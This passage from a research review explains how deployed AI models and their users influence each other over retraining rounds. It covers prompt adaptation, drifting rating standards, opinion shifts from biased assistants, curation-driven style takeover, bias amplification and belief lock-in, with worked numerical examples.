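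An experiment from December 2023 shows more directly that the deployed model affects what people write. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, its stronger successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without their knowledge. Participants didn't know which model they had. Those using DALL-E 3 without rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL-E 2, and their images were closer to the target.

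To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average similarity between the generated images and the target. The total gain then splits into two parts:

Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)]

Giving old prompts to DALL-E 3 produced a gain of 0.0084, and using prompts written for the new model added 0.0079, so about half of the improvement depended on people writing differently. The second estimate is less certain (p = 0.024). Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit when run on DALL-E 2.

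Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the longer prompts probably contained more description and not just filler. This supports the idea that people add details they had left out. But they added more detail when the model could use it, so even a faithful description of what someone wants depends partly on the model they are writing for.

When a company tests a new version on logged prompts, the test leaves out whatever users would gain by adapting their prompts, because people wrote the logged ones for the old version. In the DALL-E experiment, such a test would have missed about half of the improvement. Training on old logs has a similar drawback, because they contain few of the more demanding requests that people will make once they discover what the new version can do.

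Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because GPT-4 added details nobody had asked for or changed the meaning. It did not replace the users' own adaptation. A company that logs these rewritten prompts as if users had written them would be training on a model's guesses about what people want.

Both image studies are from 2023, and neither followed users through a later round of training. Chatbot users may adapt less, since chatbots handle ordinary language better and can ask what someone means. Kireyev's retries show that some users do reword their requests after a refusal. Prompt adaptation may also have helped make WildChat messages less diverse over time.

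### Recovering the missing requests

A company can start by comparing the refusal rates of new and long-standing users. In the worked example, if newcomers kept arriving with the original mix of requests, the model would refuse 30% of their first requests in every round, however low the overall rate had fallen. A much higher rate among new users would suggest that people were leaving or had stopped asking for what the model refuses. The check fails if the product's reputation already keeps the affected people from signing up.

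In an exit survey, the company asks people who leave what they last tried to do and whether it worked. Most won't reply, and those who do may be unusually angry or helpful. After two rounds of the worked example, 225 people have left. If a tenth answered, the company would have about 22 replies, nearly all describing the same kind of refusal. That would be enough to identify the problem but not to measure its size. Asking a random sample of current users whether they got what they needed would similarly help with conversations where the user stops replying.

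A company can also pay annotators to judge whether the model was right to refuse a random sample of the requests it refused. In the worked example, they would find that all 75 refusals in the third set of logs were mistakes, which the falling refusal rate conceals. Engineers could then give those requests extra weight in training. They could also let the model answer a random fraction of the harmless requests it nearly always refuses and see how users respond. This would supply the comparison that Kireyev lacked for Llama-2. Letting the model answer dangerous requests in this way would be hard to justify.

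Sampling refusals from the logs finds only requests that people still make. To test requests they have stopped making, a company needs prompts from outside the product. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) present AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals over time using a dataset of more than 400 social issues. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation tool, and found that the system could detect changes in company policy, including some that the companies had not announced.

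Departures cannot lower the refusal rate measured with the fixed list of topics, because the list does not depend on who still uses the product. In the worked example, repeating the original 1,000 requests would give a rate of 30% every time. But a company can't use a fixed list to learn how many people want each kind of help, and the list goes out of date as their needs change. To measure demand, the company would have to keep surveying the general public, including people who have never used its product or have stopped.

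## How users' expectations and rating standards shift

Even with a fixed list of prompts, people's judgement of the answers can change. A user may rate the same answer to the same prompt differently a year later. She may have used better models since then, grown used to this one's style, or stopped using the thumbs-up button. All of these change the rating factor, Pₜ(r | u, x, y), in the formula for a training record.

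### A rating as quality minus expectation

Researchers who study customer satisfaction have long treated it as a comparison between what people receive and what they expected. In a simple version of this idea, the rating in round t is quality minus expectation:

rₜ = qₜ − eₜ

After each round, expectation moves a fraction a of the way towards the quality that the user has just experienced:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + a(qₜ − eₜ)

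If quality rises by g every round, combining the two equations gives rₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)rₜ + g. The rating settles at g/a, where each round's improvement offsets the rise in expectation. The long-run rating therefore depends on how fast the model is improving, not on how good it is. If improvement stops, the rating shrinks by the fraction a every round and approaches zero.

In the table below, a is one half, and quality rises by 4 points a round until round 2.

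| Round | Quality | Expectation | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| 2 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| 4 | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 57 | 1 |

The model improved for three rounds and then stayed the same, but someone who saw only the ratings would conclude that it stayed the same for three rounds and then got worse.

Suppose the company trains a reward model on all six rounds without recording the dates. The weakest answers, with a quality of 50, are rated 8. The best, with a quality of 58, are rated 8, 4, 2 and 1, an average of 3.75, so the reward model would learn to score the weaker answers higher. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same problem. If users press thumbs-up when they would rate an answer at least 3, the same answer gets a thumbs-up in round 3 and a thumbs-down in round 4.

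Subtracting each round's average rating would put every round at zero and also hide the real improvement. The company could instead keep the round 0 version and occasionally show its answers to ordinary users. In round 5, users would rate the old version at 50 − 57 = −7 and the current version at 1, so the true improvement is 8 points.

People's expectations also depend on other companies' products. If expectations follow the whole field, and the field improves by g each round, an unchanged model's rating keeps falling by g each round instead of leveling off at zero.

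### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a decline in 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, and can call a tie or press "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share over the whole period was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, and went from 15.5% to 23.3% across those pairs overall.

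A new pair of models that drew 20% "both are bad" votes in 2024 would have looked worse than those fourteen pairs did in 2023 but better than they did in 2024.

Across the whole site, where newer models kept replacing older ones, the share was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Yet the average model in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. This matches the expectation model, in which ratings stay steady for a group of models that keeps improving and fall for any single model that doesn't change.

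Repeat voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who votes cannot explain the whole rise in harshness. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher the later they joined, by 1.25 points per month. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so if better models raised people's standards, the effect was gradual.

Harder prompts are another possible cause. An unchanged model will do worse on harder prompts, so people can reject more of its answers without becoming stricter. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, which lowered the estimate only to 1.57 points a month. For easy English requests with a single prompt, the estimate was 1.30 points. But the log had no text, so they could not compare verdicts on identical prompts. They also identified voters by internet address, which several people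 may share.

The votes don't show whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws. They also don't prove that better models caused the change, because average quality on the site rose almost steadily over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes over the same period.

Descriptions of a model can also shape what users expect from it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people do three tasks with one of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Participants first saw a web page that described their model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, those who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.8 among those who expected a weaker one. A smaller gap remained after the tasks, although the description had no significant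 effect on the quality of the work.

People with higher expectations gave these higher scores after use, whereas they should have given lower ones if the scores measured quality minus expectation. The scores behaved more like expectations, which move only part of the way towards experience. As the update rule also predicts, Morabito and colleagues found that changes in the scores depended on whether the model had met the person's expectations. The measured quality of the work did not predict these changes, but the measure was imprecise because GPT-5 did the scoring and agreed only modestly with human judges.

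The wording of a rating question affects what the rating measures. When asked "How good is this model?", users may give a general opinion based largely on the model's reputation. "Did this answer satisfy you?" comes closer to measuring the gap between the answer's quality and what the user expected. A thumbs-up could reflect either the general opinion or this gap.

### What side-by-side comparison removes

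Logged ratings can change over time in at least three ways that have different effects on training:

- Users' standards rise, so every answer scores lower than it would have before.
- Users' taste moves towards the model's style, so answers in that style gain on other answers of equal quality.
- Users rate on different occasions, so the log covers different exchanges even if nobody's opinion has changed.

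The difference between a higher standard and a changed taste is easier to see in a formula. Let Q(y) be the quality of answer y and S(y) the amount of the model's usual style in it. Let w be how much users like that style, and e their standard. The rating is then

r(y) = Q(y) + w · S(y) − e

When the same user compares answers A and B side by side, the difference is

r(A) − r(B) = Q(A) − Q(B) + w · [S(A) − S(B)]

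The standard e cancels out when A and B are compared, so changing it doesn't affect which one wins, but changing the taste w can. Suppose A has a quality of 6 and a style score of 0, while B has a quality of 5 and a style score of 2. If w is 0.3, A wins by 6 to 5.6. If months of exposure raise w to 0.7, B wins by 6.4 to 6.

The Arena votes for 2024 fit this formula. "Both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points over the period, while the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 1.9 points). That share had fallen by as much as 9 points in 2023, though on far fewer votes. The overall share can stay stable even when tastes change, because a shift towards one style would help the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker one in others.

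Asking users to compare two answers completely removes the effect of their standards only if they must choose one. If there is a "both are bad" button, users whose standards have risen will pick a winner in fewer comparisons. If the comparisons that drop out are mostly on hard prompts, and the stronger model's lead is greatest on those prompts, its share of the remaining votes will fall even though no one has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues suggest asking separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable.

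They also tested a correction that uses unchanged models as a reference. For each of eighteen models, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs with the model. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works for changes that affect all models alike. If users had come to prefer a newer style, the older models would have lost votes for that reason too, and the change in taste would have been counted as a higher standard.

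A change in when users choose to rate can look like a fall in quality. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 exchanges satisfy the user. When the product is new, satisfied and dissatisfied users each rate 4% of their exchanges, and 90% of the ratings are positive. Later, satisfied users lose interest and rate only 1%, while dissatisfied users still rate 4%. The log then has 90 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, so approval has dropped to 69% even though the answers and users' opinions of them are the same.

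A company can reduce this problem by choosing at random when to show two answers and ask for a preference, although users can still ignore the request. A changing mix of prompts can still affect the results. If model A wins 70% of comparisons on code and 40% on advice, it wins 55% overall when the two are equally common. When advice makes up 80% of the comparisons, A wins 46% and appears weaker than its rival. When reward models become less accurate on later data, as Meta's did, possible causes are changes in users' tastes, in the mix of rated exchanges, and in the answers themselves.

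### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Companies often collect scores and side-by-side choices after a single exchange, but a user's opinion of an assistant can change over weeks of use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

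Each person got one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had altered four of them with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, claims to have feelings, and personal disclosures. At the low end of this trait, the chatbot was cold and formal.

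After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen and ratings of the others had risen by about as much. Both types got almost the same scores for helpfulness, and this did not change significantly over the month.

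The expectation model would produce this convergence if everyone started with similar expectations and adapted to the version they were using. The difference would then shrink by the fraction a in each session, so a fall from 11 points to 4 over nineteen steps implies that a is about 5%. This is only a rough fit, and four weeks is too short to show whether the difference would disappear or settle at a lower level.

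Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants rated each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and these ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. They rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though the increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. By the end, those who had used relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same chatbot from ratings and return visits.

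Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind usually used in training, overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. They did not train a model on the early or late ratings, but a chatbot company could easily ask its users the same questions.

The researchers paid participants to keep returning, and 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session. In an ordinary product, people who tired of the chatbot could leave, and the ratings of those who stayed could then hide their growing dissatisfaction (survivorship bias). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users evaluate chat assistants, recommends following the same users for 6 to 12 months to separate this bias from real satisfaction.

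### Judgements that move towards the model

Most of the evidence that exposure to a model moves people's judgement towards the model's comes from tasks other than rating its answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people looked at groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether each group was sadder or happier on average. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. A neural network trained on their answers output "more sad" 65% of the time.

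Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. They gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Beforehand they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six blocks of trials, 61.4% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no significant change. When the researchers presented the network as a person, the figure in the last block was 55.3%, so knowing that the answers came from an AI seems to have added to their influence.

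In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they believed it had influenced them less, so a company couldn't reliably detect a shift in its users' judgement by asking them.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were white men. Participants saw six photographs of people of different races and sexes and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not shift.

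Writing assistants can change people's opinions as well. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their answers to a later survey.

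Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' attitudes moved towards a biased autocomplete tool's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments.

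One possible explanation is that writers stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and build on the tool's suggestions, a habit *Reactive Writers* (2026) calls reactive writing.

People in all these experiments judged faces, dots, photographs or political issues, and nobody rated a chatbot's answers for training. People who adopt a model's opinion will probably rate answers that express it more highly, but this is an inference from those experiments. The evidence that people come to prefer a model's style is weaker still. Kirk's participants came to like the cold chatbot more and the warm one less, so familiarity with a style can make people like it more or less. The mathematical model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that preferences always drift towards the generative model's average output.

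### Should training follow rising standards?

Rising standards may be useful information. If users reject answers that they accepted a year ago, they may have learned what a good model can do, and a company that corrects for the change would be training its model to meet last year's standards. Closer scrutiny can also make ratings more accurate. Someone who has learned to check citations will reject an invented one that she would once have approved. If the company trains only on approved answers, stricter users will give it better training data.

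This is a good reason to rely on recent ratings, but not to pool them with old ones. In the table, the round 5 ratings correctly describe how satisfied users are in that round. The reward model goes wrong because it treats the round 0 ratings as if users had applied the same standard then. A company that wants to follow current standards can give recent ratings more weight, or record the date of each rating so that the reward model can account for it.

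A higher standard that applies equally to every answer also doesn't indicate how the model should change. If every score drops by 3 points, the highest-rated answer stays the same. The company can infer from the drop that users are less satisfied, which may justify spending more on improvements, but not what to improve. Ratings are more informative when standards rise unevenly. If users become stricter about invented sources but not about tone, retraining on their ratings should make the next version invent fewer sources.

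Whether people's later judgements are more trustworthy than their earlier ones depends on what they learned in between. Kirk's participants knew their chatbot better after twenty sessions than after one, so their later ratings probably better reflect how engaging it is in regular use. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged faces less accurately after working with the biased network, so a new network trained on their later answers would have had those errors in its training data.

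Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two scores, one based on a fixed standard and one on a current standard. They also propose having people rate the same saved answers after exposure to stronger or weaker models. Every few months, a company could show its users the same saved pairs of answers, including some with known errors. If approval fell but users still preferred the same answers, their standards would have risen. If their preferences changed, the known errors would help show whether they had become better at spotting mistakes or had come to like a different style.

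## How small initial biases grow over retraining rounds

A slight preference for one style of answer has little effect on a single retraining round, but if a company keeps retraining on the answers that users choose, the effect can accumulate until almost every answer is in that style.

Suppose a chatbot writes in either a warm or a plain style. It gives each user two answers, each in a randomly drawn style, and the user picks one. When the styles differ, the warm answer wins 55% of the time. The company trains the next version only on the winners, and that version reproduces their mix of styles exactly. If p is the current share of warm answers, both answers are warm with probability p², and the styles differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The next version's share is

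p′ = p² + 0.55 · 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1p(1 − p)

| Retraining rounds | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 45 | 99% |

Users' tastes don't change in this example. If 45% of users always want plain answers and the rest always want warm ones, the win rate for warm answers stays at 55%, but the model ends up almost never writing the plain answers that nearly half of users want.

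Users' choices affect training only when the two answers differ. They differ in half of the pairs at the start but in only 18% once the warm share reaches 90%, so the share grows more slowly towards the end. The odds of a warm answer (the warm share divided by the plain share) grow by 10% to 11% every round. A warm style that started at 1% would need about 48 rounds to reach half. With a win rate of 51%, the warm share would take about 110 rounds to go from 50% to 90%, instead of 22. Running 22 rounds takes almost two years at one round a month and less than a week at four a day.

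The shift compounds because each version starts from the mix that the last one produced. If the original model wrote the pairs every time, each retraining would give the same 52.5% share of warm answers. Real companies also train on other data and rarely copy the winners exactly, so the effect would be weaker in practice than in this example. "Style" can mean any trait that users favour, such as emoji use, which increased as Meta trained its social chat model.

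### Choosing among many outputs

Wei and colleagues describe the same process for any number of possible outputs. A user sees K candidates and picks candidate x with probability

P(x) = e^(τ·r(x)) / [e^(τ·r(x₁)) + … + e^(τ·r(x_K))]

The reward r(x) measures how well a candidate matches users' preferences, and τ (tau) sets how reliably users pick the better match. With two candidates, a win rate of 55% means that τ times the difference in reward is about 0.2.

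Selecting model outputs for the next training set is called curation. The paper's curation operator, H, is the factor by which one round of curation multiplies an output's share:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x)

For the warm style, H is 1 + 0.1(1 − p), which is 1.05 at the start and 1.01 once 90% of answers are warm. Outputs with a higher reward always have a higher H, so their advantage grows every round. It grows faster when users have more answers to choose from. If they chose among a very large number of answers instead of two, the odds of a warm answer would grow by 22% a round, and 90% of answers would be warm after 11 rounds.

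Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when preferences stay fixed and a company retrains its model only on curated outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* proves that rewards then rise on average until the model produces only the highest-reward outputs that it could produce at the start. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of the rewards, so it shrinks as curation makes the rewards less varied.

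Their result also connects curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. With very many candidates, t rounds of curation give the same result as one round of RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. Ten rounds of curation therefore move a model as far as one round of RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/10. A developer who checks each version only against the previous one could miss how far the model has moved from the original.

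Some public datasets already contain curated outputs. Ferbach and colleagues point out that JourneyDB, a collection of Midjourney images, includes only pictures that users asked to enlarge. Anyone who trains an image model on it is training on those users' choices without knowing which pictures they rejected.

### When users' taste follows the model

With fixed preferences, the favoured style wins however rare it is at the start. This changes if users come to like what they see most often. In the model of Wei and colleagues, a list of numbers w represents users' preferences, and another list, φ(x), represents the features of output x. The reward is higher when the two lists match more closely. After each round, preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new version's output:

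wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β · (average φ under pₜ₊₁)

A single number d can describe users' preference between two styles, from −1 for plain to 1 for warm. Suppose the warm style's win rate is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), and each round d moves a tenth of the way towards the share of answers that are warm minus the share that are plain. Suppose also that users start with a slight preference for plain answers, but 70% of the model's answers are warm.

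| Retraining rounds | Share of warm answers | Warm style's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 64% | 50% |
| 12 | 71% | 55% |
| 21 | 91% | 62% |

Users initially prefer plain answers, so retraining on their choices first makes warm answers rarer. But users still see more warm answers than plain ones, and by round 5 this exposure has cancelled out their original preference. Warm answers then become dominant. If preferences had stayed fixed, plain answers would have become dominant instead.

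Wei and colleagues prove that, when a company trains only on curated outputs, every possible output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces nothing else and users' preferences match it. They also prove that an output with a large enough lead in both the model's production and users' preferences will take over. The proof requires a very large lead. If the outputs share no features, one must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces. The table shows that a much smaller lead can be enough, but the proof does not cover such cases.

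An output's equilibrium is also unstable if another output has exactly the same features. Users then have no reason to prefer one over the other, so curation can't eliminate either. This could preserve some variety in wording while the model loses variety in the features users care about.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people come to like what they are exposed to. If they instead tire of whatever is common, as Kirk's participants seemed to do with warm chatbots, their tastes will shift toward the rarer style.

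### How much outside data prevents a takeover

Reference data is training data that does not depend on the deployed model, such as text written by people who have never used it. Suppose the company mixes in reference data that is half warm and half plain, while users keep their fixed 55% preference for warmth. The model then settles at the same balance of warm and plain wherever it starts.

| Reference data in each training set | Long-run share of warm answers |
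|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |

Even a little reference data prevents a complete takeover, but removing most of the bias takes a large amount. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that mixing in real data does not bring a model trained on curated data back to the real distribution. If the process starts from that distribution, the reward still rises above its initial level.

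More reference data is necessary when users' taste follows the model. In the example with drifting preferences, the starting point affects where the model settles unless reference data makes up at least 20% of the training set. With 10%, the model settles at 87% warm or 87% plain, depending on where it and its users began.

Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data always produces a single equilibrium, which the model and its users approach from any starting point. Their condition guarantees this but demands far more reference data than may be needed. Let η (eta) be the curated share of the training set. The condition is

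η(Lₚ + 2L_w) < 1, with Lₚ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ)

The two L terms limit how strongly one round can magnify a small change in the model's output or in users' preferences. In the example with drifting preferences, τ is 1, and the condition requires 99.7% reference data, although 20% is enough. The paper acknowledges that its limits assume the worst case.

A company also has to find data that the model has not influenced. Recent web text may contain the model's answers, and Jakesch's experiment suggests that even text people write themselves can reflect an assistant's opinions. Manipulated feedback is another problem. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), by two of the same researchers, reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model when attackers had tampered with the selection.

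### Tests with image models and GPT-2

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on image generators and a small language model. The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, including airplanes and cats. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images. The researchers selected 5,000 of them using a formula that stood in for users, then trained the model for another 1,000 steps.

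When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes and training used only selected images, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% within 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images in each training set, the classes stayed close to equal with either initial preference. With 50% real images, airplanes levelled off at about half of the output.

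A second kind of image generator moved more slowly, reaching about 60% airplanes after ten rounds, and its pictures became blurry. Three runs with different random seeds finished between 58.29% and 59.02%.

The text experiment used GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, and AG News, a collection of 127,600 news texts on four subjects. Each round kept 2,500 of 5,000 generated texts. With simulated users who preferred sports and no real texts in the training mix, sports made up more than 90% of the output by round ten. Adding real texts again limited this shift. Even when the researchers trained GPT-2 only on an equal mix of subjects, its output was uneven, so part of the imbalance came from imperfect learning.

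These experiments show that the mechanism can operate in trained models as well as in equations. They are weaker evidence of how fast it would operate in a commercial chatbot, because the simulated preferences were much stronger than a 55% win rate. An airplane would beat a clear picture of anything else about 99% of the time. At that strength, the theorem would allow less than one curated example in ten billion, but the stable runs used one in ten. The experiments therefore support using reference data well outside the range the proof covers.

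The theory also predicts that airplanes would take over faster than they did in the experiment. With preferences this strong and a very large number of candidates, the formula gives a rise from 10% to about 94% in one round. The change may have been slower because a short training run doesn't fully replace the old mix. The supply of images may also have slowed it, since 10,000 candidates include only about 1,000 airplanes at first. If no image was selected twice, airplanes could make up at most a fifth of the first 5,000 images selected. A company would need to measure how completely each retraining changes its model before using the formula to predict how many rounds a takeover would take.

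Users' preferences hardly drifted in the main runs, where β, the rate at which they adapt to the model's output, was only 0.01. When β was 0.3, airplanes came to dominate the model's output more slowly, because users first adapted to the varied output and became less selective. Users who adapt quickly can therefore slow one category's rise to dominance, at least while the model still produces a balanced mix.

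The researchers also tried choosing the reference data so that frogs, horses, ships and trucks would each keep at least 8% of the output. When half of the training set was an equal mix of real images, these classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. A set with only 33% real images, chosen mostly from the protected classes, kept them at 8.4% to 11.3%. This worked because they knew which classes to protect, and a company would have more trouble protecting a kind of answer that nobody had thought to measure.

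### Bias that grows without any preference

A model can amplify a bias even when users do not choose between its outputs. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that labels photographs. Some users publish its labels online, and the developer later collects them as training data.

Suppose two thirds of the female healthcare workers pictured in a dataset are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A program that always gives the most likely label will call every woman a nurse. If half of all new labels come from the program and half from people, the share labelled "nurse" in the dataset will rise from 67% towards 83%. If the program instead draws labels at random in the proportions it learned, it will still mislabel many of the women, but the share labelled "nurse" will stay at 67%, so the program won't add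 to the overall bias.

The paper calls a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in the model's output stays within a small error δ (delta) of the bias in its training data. Suppose each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model. The model's bias can then never differ from the original human data by more than

[(m + k) / m] · δ

If δ is one percentage point and people supply half of the new examples, the limit is two points, however many rounds follow. If they supply a tenth, the limit is ten points. The feedback still occurs, but a steady supply of human labels keeps its effect bounded.

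Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on image classification, gender bias in picture descriptions, and text generation. Gender bias in the picture descriptions grew considerably. In text generation, toxicity and repetition grew, but much less when the model sampled words at random than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence of words.

Sampling would not stop warm answers from taking over, because that example already assumes perfect sampling (δ = 0) and the bias comes from discarding the losing answers. Taori and Hashimoto's limit applies when model outputs enter the dataset without selection. They also assume that the model does not affect which inputs people supply, whereas a chatbot can change both its users and their questions. A company can reduce the amplification caused by its model's choice of words and still have amplification caused by its users' choices.

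### From shared styles to shared beliefs

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to beliefs. They propose that a chatbot can make a whole population confident of something false by learning opinions from its users and repeating them back.

In the mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user regularly receives a new measurement with some random error. Users do not talk to one another, but they all read the chatbot's estimate, which combines theirs. A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to the others' stated certainty. Here it needs only two values, λ₁ (lambda) for the chatbot's trust in each user and λ₂ for each user's trust in the chatbot. A value of 1 means full trust, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of the other's stated certainty.

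Adding the certainty of two estimates is correct when they come from independent evidence, but the chatbot's estimate already includes what each user told it. A user who treats it as independent counts her own earlier evidence twice, becomes too confident, and passes that confidence back to the chatbot.

Suppose every user has one unit of certainty. The chatbot collects (N − 1)λ₁ units, and each user then receives (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units back. The critical threshold is

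(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Above the threshold, old evidence gains weight each time it goes around the loop. If the product is 1.1, one unit of evidence grows to about 117 after 50 trips. New measurements add certainty only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no influence, and everyone keeps an estimate that depends largely on early errors. All 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1 settled on a false value. Below the threshold, old evidence fades. At 0.9, less than 1% of it remains after 50 trips, and the users' estimates approach the truth.

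With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction crosses the threshold. If the chatbot's trust in each user stays the same as more people join, lock-in looks almost inevitable for a product with millions of users. If the chatbot instead averages their views, its total trust in them, (N − 1)λ₁, might stay at 1, and lock-in would then occur only if each user trusted the chatbot more than herself. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

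"False" in this theorem means any value other than the exact truth, so if the early measurements were good, the population could become locked into an answer that was almost right. The theorem shows that people would stop learning from new evidence, but not that they would be badly wrong.

### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions on a political or social topic taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an expert authority. In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own, and the group members then revised theirs according to an assigned level of trust. GPT-4.1 scored every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at each end.

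The agents' opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. In a debate about whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, the agents began in two camps and were nearly unanimous after 200 rounds. The researchers report the same pattern across eight runs.

The instructions may have caused some of this. They described the authority as an expert and required the agents to take an unambiguous stance without saying that the issue was complex. Requiring a clear stance would push opinions away from the middle even if the authority had no effect. The agents also received no new evidence from outside the group, although the mathematical model depends on how people weigh such evidence. The researchers did not retrain the authority, but only put the latest opinions in its prompt. The simulation shows that repeated exchanges with a central source can produce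 agreement among copies of one language model, but it doesn't test what happens when a deployed model is retrained on data it has influenced.

### Did new GPT versions narrow what people wrote?

Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real use by analysing WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

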